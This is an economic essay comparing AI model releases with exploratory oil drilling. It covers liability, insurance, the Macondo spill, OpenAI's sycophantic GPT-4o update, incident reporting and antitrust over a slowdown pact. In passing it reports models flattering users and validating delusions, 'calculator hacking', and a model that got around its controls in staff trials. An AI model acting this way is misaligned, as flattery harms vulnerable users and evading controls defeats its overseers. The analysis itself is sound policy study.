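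The damage from a developer's release has no fixed limit, even if the developer always stops in time. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by contrast, a company that tries out AI in its own business can lose no more than the cost of the trial. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

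### Which releases are close to reversible

A release is easiest to undo when the developer hosts the model, only a few customers use it for a few weeks, and an older model is ready to replace it. If the developer has also said in advance what would make it end the release, this is close to the case in which Gans lets the planner withdraw the AI. An open-weight release is close to his irreversible case from the first day, even if the developer meant it for only a few people.

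A general release of a hosted model is easy to reverse at first and gets harder to reverse over time. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days, when hardly anyone had had time to depend on it. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o after about 15 months, and users forced the company to bring it back. A developer can therefore most easily act on problems that appear in the first few weeks. By the time a slow harm becomes visible, many more people will rely on the model and much of the damage will already have happened.

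Hosting a model also offers little protection against a danger that needs only one successful request. If a user gets working instructions for a biological weapon on the first day, the developer can close the account and switch off the model that evening, but the user will still have the instructions.

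## Who bears the losses, and whether revenue misleads

Two of the five conditions for drilling at a loss to learn are especially hard for a model release to meet. First, the driller has to bear the losses himself, but a model can harm people who have never used it, and its developer may never have to compensate them. Second, the driller's income has to reflect what he needs to learn, but a model's revenue reflects how much people want it, which is weak evidence of whether it is safe.

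### When the developer pays for part of the harm

Gans's reversible case can illustrate how much it matters who bears the losses. With the same numbers as before (a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9), release benefits society on average only if the chance of harm is below 0.39. If the developer gets the whole benefit but bears only half the damage, it profits on average as long as the chance of harm is below 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Between these two limits, the developer can expect to profit from a release that makes society worse off on average.

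| Share of the damage the developer bears | Highest chance of harm at which it would release | What society expects from a release at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Half | 0.66 | −1.31 |
| A quarter | 1.00 | −3.00 |

The last column assumes that the developer withdraws an AI that proves harmful. If the developer bears less than a quarter of the damage, it has no financial reason to do so, and the release is irreversible in practice, even if the model would be easy to switch off. Society should then accept the release only if the chance of harm is below 0.25.

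These numbers are invented, and the assumption that the developer gets the whole benefit is too strong. Customers pay for a model because it is worth more to them than the price, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. A developer that gets half the benefit and bears half the damage has the same limit as society, 0.39. If it gets half the benefit and bears all the damage, its limit falls to 0.21, and it will hold back some models that society would be better off having.

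So making developers pay for everything could go too far. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Patients may have been better off without some of the missing implants, but probably not all of them. Full liability also works less well when a developer underestimates the risk, as Guerreiro and colleagues showed for taxes.

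### The Macondo blowout

Exploratory wells can also harm outsiders. On April 20, 2010, BP was finishing an exploratory well in the Macondo Prospect, off Louisiana, when oil and gas escaped up the well and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, 11 workers died and four million barrels of oil spilled over 87 days, the largest spill in the history of marine oil drilling.

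BP found oil at Macondo, but the oil spilled, and fishermen, shopkeepers and charter boat captains along the coast lost income even though they had no share in the well. An AI model can likewise be a commercial success and also hurt people.

US law already had rules for such a case. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the companies responsible for a spill are strictly liable, so they must pay for the clean-up and for damages even if they were not at fault. But the Act also limits liability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* explains, and the limit on damages for an offshore well was $75 million. A trust fund, financed largely by a tax on each barrel of oil, covered costs above the limit, up to $1 billion per incident.

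A limit like this can change the decision to drill. The driller with two sites and the 0.6 link expects to gain 5. If drilling also carries a 1% chance of causing 3,000 of damage to outsiders, he and they together expect to lose 25. But if the law limits what he owes them to 100, his own expected profit falls only from 5 to 4, so he still drills. Jones (2010), in *Drill Baby . . . Spill Baby*, argued that the real limit contributed to the disaster. That is hard to prove in BP's case, because the limit never covered clean-up costs or fines, and BP had a great deal to lose from those alone.

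In October 2010 BP told the court that it chose to waive the limit, according to Claims Journal (2010). Under pressure from the Obama administration, it also set up a $20 billion compensation fund, more than 260 times the limit. BP may have given up less than the size of the fund suggests, because the limit does not apply to gross negligence and a federal judge later found BP grossly negligent. BP also agreed to a $5.5 billion penalty under the Clean Water Act and up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

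The victims were at least lucky that BP could afford all this. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* suggests that policymakers consider what would have happened if BP had refused to pay for the response or to set up a claims process. A wildcatter with enough money for five or six wells would have gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy limits what a company pays, whatever its legal liability, so most of the loss would have stayed with the people who suffered it.

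After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the government changed how it regulated offshore drilling as well as collecting money. It halted deepwater drilling for more than four months, and by the end of 2011 it had split up the agency that both collected revenue from oil leases and policed well safety. In 2012 Congress passed the RESTORE Act, which directs 80% of the Clean Water Act penalties to restoring the Gulf coast's environment and economy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*. Oil companies had been drilling in the Gulf for decades before the spill, so even a mature industry learned some of its safety lessons from an accident that harmed other people.

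### Who pays for harm from AI

The United States seems to have no AI equivalent of the Oil Pollution Act, so people who say a model harmed them rely mostly on older, more general law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14. Eight came from state attorneys general, who coordinated their suits, and five from private plaintiffs. Florida had already sued in June, and California courts have combined many earlier private suits into one proceeding. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a July suit in which a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

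The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and supporting users' delusions. They also say OpenAI has rushed from one release to the next without enough testing. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so a court there may have to consider whether a developer can be liable for the test itself. The courts have not yet ruled on any of these claims.

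The European Union has gone further. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, so it generally excludes models already in use by then. People can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and a company cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability. Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But if the technology makes this excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the company proves otherwise. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) predicts more claims as a result.

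Even so, the directive covers only part of the harm a model could do. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work. A company hacked with the help of an AI model would have to rely on another law, and so would a country whose reputation suffers from forged documents.

The directive also exempts a manufacturer from paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer that says only real use can reveal a certain harm is close to making this defence. If a court accepted it, the people whose losses first revealed the defect would have to bear those losses themselves.

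However, the exemption is unlikely to last long. It depends on what people could know at any time while the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Once use had revealed the defect in a hosted model, the developer would probably be liable for harm that followed. A developer also cannot escape liability by showing that its own later update introduced the defect. On this reading, European law would leave users to bear the losses from an undiscoverable defect only until use revealed it.

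Insurance could fill some of the gaps, but insurers have been reducing their cover for AI. For years, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. One excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" it (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The insurer Berkley had already written its own exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Nobody knows yet how many insurers will use these clauses, and some may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

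Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, not to the companies that develop it. If the insurer refuses a claim and the business cannot pay, the victim has to seek compensation from the developer or bear the loss. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that sees a business opportunity in this gap in coverage. Harbor monitors a customer's AI agents, blocks bad decisions before they take effect and covers some of the remaining risk with its own money.

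Insurers have good reasons to be nervous about AI. They normally rely on covering large numbers of separate accidents that do not all happen at once. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that passes a whole run of faulty goods on a production line, leading to thousands of identical claims. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a premium, and there are few for AI. Premiums would otherwise be an excellent way to charge for harm in advance, but insurers seem to be waiting until other people's losses provide enough data to set them.

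A leading developer could pay for a fairly large disaster. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, more than six times BP's compensation fund. But that would not be enough for the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic warns about in its share prospectus.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The second difference between oil and AI concerns good news. OpenAI had plenty of good news in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by flattering people or agreeing with whatever they say. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, on April 29 and May 2.

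The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), begins by describing how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its replies, and adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the replies are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave the model fresher data.

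Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. The resulting model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch. Its offline tests, which put set questions to a model before any user has it, generally looked good, though none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version without choosing it and seemed to like it when OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model, who said that it "felt"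 slightly off. Despite this warning, OpenAI launched the update because the users' reactions were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use and user comments over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

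The release was quite a good way to learn about the model. Within a weekend, the public noticed a fault that the tests had not detected, and OpenAI quickly reversed the update. But the testers had already partly noticed the problem, without putting anyone at risk. The A/B test is more troubling, because it produced misleading evidence and OpenAI acted on it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with a few users produces either useful information or none. More users would not have helped here, because the test measured how much people liked the model, and they liked it partly because of the fault.

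OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone had called the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers reportedly released it anyway because people in the A/B test had come back to ChatGPT more often. If this is right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it later described.

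The problem also predated the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, Altman and other leaders were getting strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The version that OpenAI restored in April had some of the same fault. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases are not limited to the five days of the update, and it is very hard to show what part a chatbot played in any one of them.

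OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, announce small updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It had learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and it made such conversations a bigger part of its safety work.

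These are sensible changes, and the first is the most important because it establishes which kind of evidence takes priority when the two conflict. Commercial pressure makes such a promise harder to keep. The Decoder reports that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's later forecasts of misbehaviour covered emotional dependence, though the one for GPT-5.4 was much too low.

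### What popularity says about safety

OpenAI doesn't mention revenue in either of its accounts, and most people who used GPT-4o paid nothing. But a company that sells subscriptions needs people to come back, and according to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT used daily and weekly return rates as the main measures of success. If sycophancy raises those rates, it will probably raise revenue too.

How much a model's popularity reveals about its safety depends on how often harmful models become popular compared with harmless ones. Suppose a developer thinks that 30% of its updates are harmful and that 60% of the harmless ones become popular. If only 20% of the harmful ones become popular, the chance that a popular update is harmful falls to about 13%. If 60% do, the chance stays at 30%. If 90% do, because the harm comes from flattery that people enjoy, it rises to 39%. The popular update's sales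 would be the same in all three cases, so the developer couldn't tell from them which case applied.

Sales are most informative about faults that hurt the paying customer straight away. A company that buys a coding agent will notice if the agent deletes its files, and will cancel. Someone who comes to rely on a flattering chatbot may renew the subscription without noticing any harm. A user who generates propaganda gets what he wanted, and the harm falls on other people. The propagandists that OpenAI banned in October 2026 counted as active users until OpenAI found them.

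A model that causes these kinds of harm also does more damage the more popular it is. A wildcatter who strikes a big field usually has good reason to celebrate, though BP's Macondo well struck oil and then blew out in April 2010. A developer whose model suddenly becomes popular has a reason to look more closely at why people like it.

A company can end up with a sycophantic model even if it never trains the model to keep people coming back. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that releasing an update only if it improves return rates works much like a step of training, in which a change is kept only if it raises the score. Suppose that each of 20 updates is equally likely to make a model slightly more or slightly less flattering, and that flattery brings people back. If the company releases them all, the changes roughly cancel out. If it releases only those that raise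 return rates, it unintentionally selects about ten updates that increase flattery and none that reduce it. Real updates also bring people back by being useful, so the effect would be weaker in practice.

The states suing OpenAI make a cruder version of this argument. They present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and increase engagement. OpenAI says the sycophancy was an accident. Whether it was deliberate will matter in court, but much less to anyone trying to use revenue as a sign of safety, since revenue would mislead them either way.

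### What the money pays for

A good argument on the other side is that revenue pays for safety. Frontier models are so expensive to train that hardly anyone could study them closely if no company sold them. Revenue also pays the staff who build safeguards and look for misuse, and a company with money can compensate the people it harms, as BP did.

The money does not have to go to safety, though. The states accuse OpenAI of failing to keep a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. The argument is also about a company's total revenue, so it does little to justify any single release. If a developer spends 5% of its revenue on safety, a model that brings in $100 pays for $5 of safety work. That work counts in favour of releasing the model only if it prevents more harm than the model causes. A developer that already sells a safer model could fund the research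 from that model's revenue instead.

### The public as test subjects

If a release is partly a test, the people it affects are partly test subjects, and almost none of them have agreed to be. Writers on engineering ethics have made this objection to new technologies since at least the 1980s. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel develops it in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), which covers any technology whose risks and benefits people have too little experience to know.

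Van de Poel starts from the ethics of medical research, where each participant has to give informed consent. He accepts that this will not work for a technology that affects whole communities, since one person's refusal would stop it for everybody. He asks instead that those affected know about the experiment and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. The people running it should have no other reasonable way to learn what they want to know, should increase its scale gradually, and should be willing to stop.

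By these standards, OpenAI's April 2025 update has a mixed record. The company began with a small test, and it later stopped the release quickly. But it went from that test to all of ChatGPT's users in two days, although more work by its expert testers might have settled the question. It also did not announce the update, because it expected users would hardly notice, so they could not have known there was anything to agree to.

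The usual reply is that every new product is an experiment on the public. Nobody fully understood cars or social media before people used them, and requiring everyone's consent would have stopped both. This is partly right, and it explains why van de Poel looks for substitutes for consent. But society does not leave every product to the market. Drug companies, for example, must test new medicines on volunteers before selling them. The reply also fits ordinary uncertainty better than cases where a company already suspects a particular danger and releases the product partly to find out. A developer that justifies a release by what it will learn about harm can hardly call the experiment incidental.

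Users of a chatbot can stop using it, and OpenAI's plan to let volunteers test some models first would give a few of them a real choice. Outsiders have no such choice. A landowner who leases a site to a driller signs a contract and gets a share of the oil, but nobody asked Louisiana's fishermen about the Macondo well. Similarly, a developer cannot ask everyone who might read a forged document or depend on a hospital hit by a cyberattack. Their protection has to come from regulators before the release or from compensation afterwards, which is of little use to anyone who has died.

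## What one release teaches about the next, and who learns it

The last of the five conditions for drilling a well at a loss in order to learn from it is that the result affects later choices. For a model release, the lesson must apply to the next model and come in time to affect decisions about it. Rival companies may learn the same lesson, although they took none of the risk.

### How far a lesson carries

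Iterative deployment assumes continuity between one model and the next, but OpenAI also calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Both can be true because AI models can grow steadily more useful even if the way developers train them changes suddenly. OpenAI described reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as a new paradigm, and it wanted to learn from real-world use how to make them safe. This suggests that experience with older models had not fully shown it how.

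OpenAI's figures on misbehaviour suggest that much of what is learned from one model applies to closely related ones, since GPT-5.2 was a fairly good guide to GPT-5.4 for the typical category of misbehaviour. But calculator hacking tripled, and experience with earlier models would have been falsely reassuring about the long-running model that OpenAI tried out on its own staff.

Lessons about users probably last longer than lessons about a particular model. A propagandist who wants help with progress reports will want it from the next model too, but a quirk like calculator hacking can disappear or return when training changes.

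Oil companies have a formula for how much a drilling result at one site changes the chance of oil at another. *War of Attrition in oil exploration under uncertainty* (Mesz, Dias and Brandão, 2022) applies it to two neighbouring sites, using the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If both sites start with the same chance of oil and the correlation is 0.5, a success at one moves the other's chance halfway to certainty, and a failure moves it halfway to zero.

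The same rule applies to harm. Suppose each model in a series has a 30% chance of being harmful, and the correlation between each model and the next is 0.5. If later models resemble the first only through the models in between, their correlation with the first halves with each further model. The table uses the same benefit of 1 and damage of 4, for a single period, so a release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%.

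| Models after the first | Chance of harm if the first was harmless | Chance of harm if the first was harmful | Value of knowing the first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 65% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 47.5% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 26.3% | 38.8% | 0 |

The result still gives a little information about the third successor, but a developer that counts everyone's losses would hold that model back whatever the result was, so the information has no value. The developer would normally have newer results from the models in between, unless the harm took so long to appear that three more models came out first.

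### Slow harms and fast releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It had about four months to learn from GPT-5.4 before releasing GPT-5.6, and about two months to learn from GPT-5.6 before releasing GPT-6 Astra. In practice it had less time to use those lessons in the next model, because a developer settles much of a model's training well before release.

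Some faults appear quickly. The public noticed within a weekend that a GPT-4o update was sycophantic. Effects on employment take much longer to appear, as research on young workers shows.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examines monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The November 2025 version, with data up to September, found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs. The August 2026 revision, which uses more data, up to June 2026, puts the gap at 19%. It finds no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

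The researchers first documented the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. One reason for the delay may be that firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Reduced hiring is harder to notice because dismissed workers can complain, while nobody announces the jobs a company decided not to advertise.

Even now, the cause is uncertain. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI. The researchers therefore call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

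*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no clear effect. It used a US government survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates with unemployment among older graduates and among young people without a degree. In June, July and August 2026, unemployment had not risen significantly among recent graduates relative to either group. The result was the same when the count included people who said they wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployment. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be detectable.

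Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not counted among the workers in the first study's exposed occupations, but is not counted as unemployed in the second. Still, nearly four years after ChatGPT, economists do not agree on whether AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people.

Employers use many companies' models at once, so any answer about how AI affects hiring will be about AI in general, and OpenAI won't learn from it whether it should have released GPT-5.6. The answer may still apply unusually well to later models, because hiring decisions probably depend more on what AI can do than on how a developer trained it. Governments could use the answer at least as well as developers could.

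Progress is also getting faster, which leaves less time to learn from each model. Staff at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

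The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the earlier pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the speed of progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects the doubling. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed it. Days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

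If progress has doubled in speed, a developer that keeps to its old release schedule makes each new model twice as big an advance on the last, so lessons are less likely to carry over. It could keep the advances the same size by releasing models twice as often, but it would then have half as long to learn from each. In either case, a harm that takes two years to appear now appears after as much progress as four years used to bring. AI may also speed up some research on model safety, but it does little for the slowest lessons, such as those that depend on waiting for this year's students to graduate.

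METR's published assessment leaves out most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". An oil company usually learns more from a neighbour's well than other AI developers can learn from this assessment.

### Waiting for the neighbour to drill

From the 1950s the US government sold leases to look for oil and gas under the Gulf of Mexico. The winning bidder had five years to start an exploratory well or lose the lease. Nobody could drill before the sale, so bidders had only seismic surveys to rely on. Neighbouring leases often covered similar rock. Their owners could see when somebody drilled nearby and could usually soon tell whether they had found anything, so each company had a reason to let a neighbour drill first.

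*The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) covers 2,255 of these leases, all off Texas and Louisiana and sold between 1954 and 1980. It groups leases that the government sold in the same area in the same year. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of the remaining undrilled leases that companies drilled each year.

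| Size of the group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 leases | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| More than 20 leases | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

Drilling was high at first, fell, and then rose sharply to a peak in the last three months before the leases expired. Companies drilled their most promising sites early and left the doubtful ones for later. Wells drilled in the final year were less likely to produce worthwhile amounts of oil or gas, and the finds were smaller. Companies let about a quarter of the leases expire without drilling, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million each for them in 1972 dollars.

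A company's own bid was a good guide to whether it would drill in the first year, but by the fifth year it no longer was. By then companies seemed to rely more on what had happened nearby. The evidence for this is weaker than Hendricks and Porter expected, since successful wells nearby did little to encourage more drilling. They suggest that news of a success may have travelled more slowly than news of the drilling itself.

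Differences between sites can explain why drilling slowed after the first year, but not why it picked up at the end. The companies also don't seem to have coordinated. A well took about three months to set up and drill, so neighbours who took turns could have finished comfortably within five years, but in most groups of more than 10 leases, drilling continued into the final year. About two thirds of the smaller groups finished earlier, so companies with only a few neighbours may have cooperated.

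### The waiting game

Hendricks and Porter explain the delay with a model that economists call a war of attrition. In the simplest version, two companies have neighbouring leases, and each decides in every period whether to drill or wait.

Suppose a company expects to earn 10 if it drills now. If its neighbour drills first, the company can see the result and avoid a dry hole, so it expects to earn 20 by deciding in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, that 20 is worth 19 today. If neither company drills, both face the same choice one period later.

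If the neighbour were certain to drill now, the company would wait, and if the neighbour were certain never to drill first, waiting would only waste time. In the balanced outcome, each company drills with a probability *q* that leaves the other indifferent between drilling and waiting:

10 = 0.95 × [20*q* + 10(1 − *q*)]

The left side is the payoff from drilling now. The right side is the payoff from waiting, when the neighbour drills with probability *q*. The solution is *q* = 0.5/9.5, or about 5% per period. With 20 periods in the lease, there is a 13% chance that neither company drills before the last period, when both drill because they have nothing left to wait for. Hendricks and Porter put rough figures for the Gulf into the same equation and also got about 5% per quarter.

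Each company has an expected payoff of 10, the same as if it had drilled at once, because the cost of delay cancels the benefit of free information. If they agreed that one would drill now and the other would wait for the result, their expected payoffs would be 10 and 19, for a total of 29 instead of 20, and they could split the gain.

A company with most of the leases in an area has less reason to wait. It has to drill some of them anyway to learn about the rest, so it may as well start early.

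### A prize for being first

Now add a prize for any company that drills before its neighbour has done so. If both drill in the same period, both get it. A prize of 5 raises the probability of drilling from 5% to 16% per period, and a prize of 8 raises it to 47%. Above 9, nobody waits. Drilling now then earns more than 19, which is the most that a company could hope for by waiting. (If companies that drilled together had to split the prize, it would have to be above 18 before both were certain to drill at once.)

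In the race, each company drills before it can learn from the other. Excluding the prize, they earn a combined 20, the same as when both wait. They would still do better by taking turns, but neither has a reason to go second.

A waiting game ends easily. In an example by Mesz and colleagues with two identical sites, neither company drills when oil is below about $70 a barrel, because both are waiting for a better price. Above $76, each drills whatever the other does. Each hopes the other will go first only when the price is between those two. If the sites differ enough, one company stops waiting and drills.

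The leading AI developers look much more like companies in a race. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it gained customers, capital and attention that a later release would probably not have brought. Companies that only use AI have more reason to wait and see what happens to others.

Secrecy also makes a race more likely. If a company could learn only half as much from its neighbour's well, waiting would earn it 15 instead of 20, and a prize of 4.25 would be enough to start a race. A rival can use a released model and see roughly how many people like it, so the commercial lesson spreads quickly. After ChatGPT's release, every other developer could see that people wanted a chatbot. But a rival can't see the conversations in which OpenAI finds propagandists, or the staff sessions in which a model got around its controls, so the most useful safety lessons may spread the least.

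A race between AI developers can also do extra harm to outsiders. If two models share a flaw and come out in the same week, both sets of users suffer from it, even though the second developer could have learned most of what it learns from the first release.

### Reporting results and reporting accidents

Most governments that oversee oil exploration require companies to report the results of wildcat wells, according to Mesz and colleagues. Rules for AI developers are newer and require less. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

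These rules are mainly a way for a government to learn that something has gone very wrong. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, so a rival would have to wait for an anonymized annual summary. The law also mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report its sycophantic update. Its competitors learned about that fault because OpenAI chose to publish an account of it.

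A reporting rule that covers only accidents leaves out releases without incidents, the equivalent of successful wells. An oil company can compare its neighbours' dry holes with their discoveries and estimate the odds of finding oil. If three developers each reported one incident, a fourth would still not know how many models with similar safeguards had caused no trouble.

Developers also share some findings voluntarily. OpenAI says it openly shares safety-related insights that can help the whole field, and Anthropic has published findings from Project Glasswing. After reading OpenAI's accounts, other developers could test for sycophancy or slow evasion of safeguards. But each company decides what to include, and Anthropic's redactions show that a safety finding can also be a commercial secret.

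One side effect of a broader duty to publish is that a developer might look less hard for problems it would have to report. A developer can choose not to search its users' conversations for such problems, whereas a driller can't avoid finding out whether a well is dry.

Second, public results make it more attractive to wait for somebody else to go first. In the example, full disclosure raises the prize needed to start a race from 4.25 to 9. A government that wants oil wells drilled would see this as a drawback, but anyone who thinks AI developers are moving too fast should see it as an advantage. The advantage is probably small if the prize for being first is far above 9.

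### Whether rivals may cooperate

Oil companies had legal ways to share risks and information in the Gulf. Some bid for leases together, though after 1975 the government barred eight named companies from bidding with one another. The government also encouraged companies with leases over the same pool of oil to share the revenue by an agreed rule, such as in proportion to the acreage each held above the pool. This stops them from drilling too many wells to extract the oil first. Revenue sharing applied to 383 of the 2,255 leases.

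The law on cooperation between AI developers is less settled. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. When Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, he thought the companies would need "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day.

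Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). On September 18, four paying subscribers sued all four companies, seeking triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

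The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Stan explains that it treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. It doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The subscribers accept that any company may slow down on its own, or ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to an agreement between competitors, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable.

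The waiting game shows why this dispute is hard to avoid. The two drillers gain 9 by agreeing that one will go first and the other will wait. They need to agree on timing to get the full benefit, because a company that has already drilled can't use the other's result. The subscribers are challenging that part of the AI companies' plan. Customers hardly notice when two oil companies take turns, because one well adds very little to the world's supply, but if the leading AI developers slow down together, their subscribers have few comparable products to switch to.

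The subscribers want each company to decide for itself, but competition can keep a company from slowing down alone. Government rules that applied to every company would solve this without a private agreement, but President Trump rejected calls for such regulation in September.

Officials have shown little sympathy for an exemption either. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", or trying to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). These suspicions are reasonable, because a company that is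 ahead benefits from a slowdown if it keeps rivals from catching up.

Many lawyers think developers can share a lot without a new antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law already offers several ways to do collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Most experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the federal agencies were already updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000.

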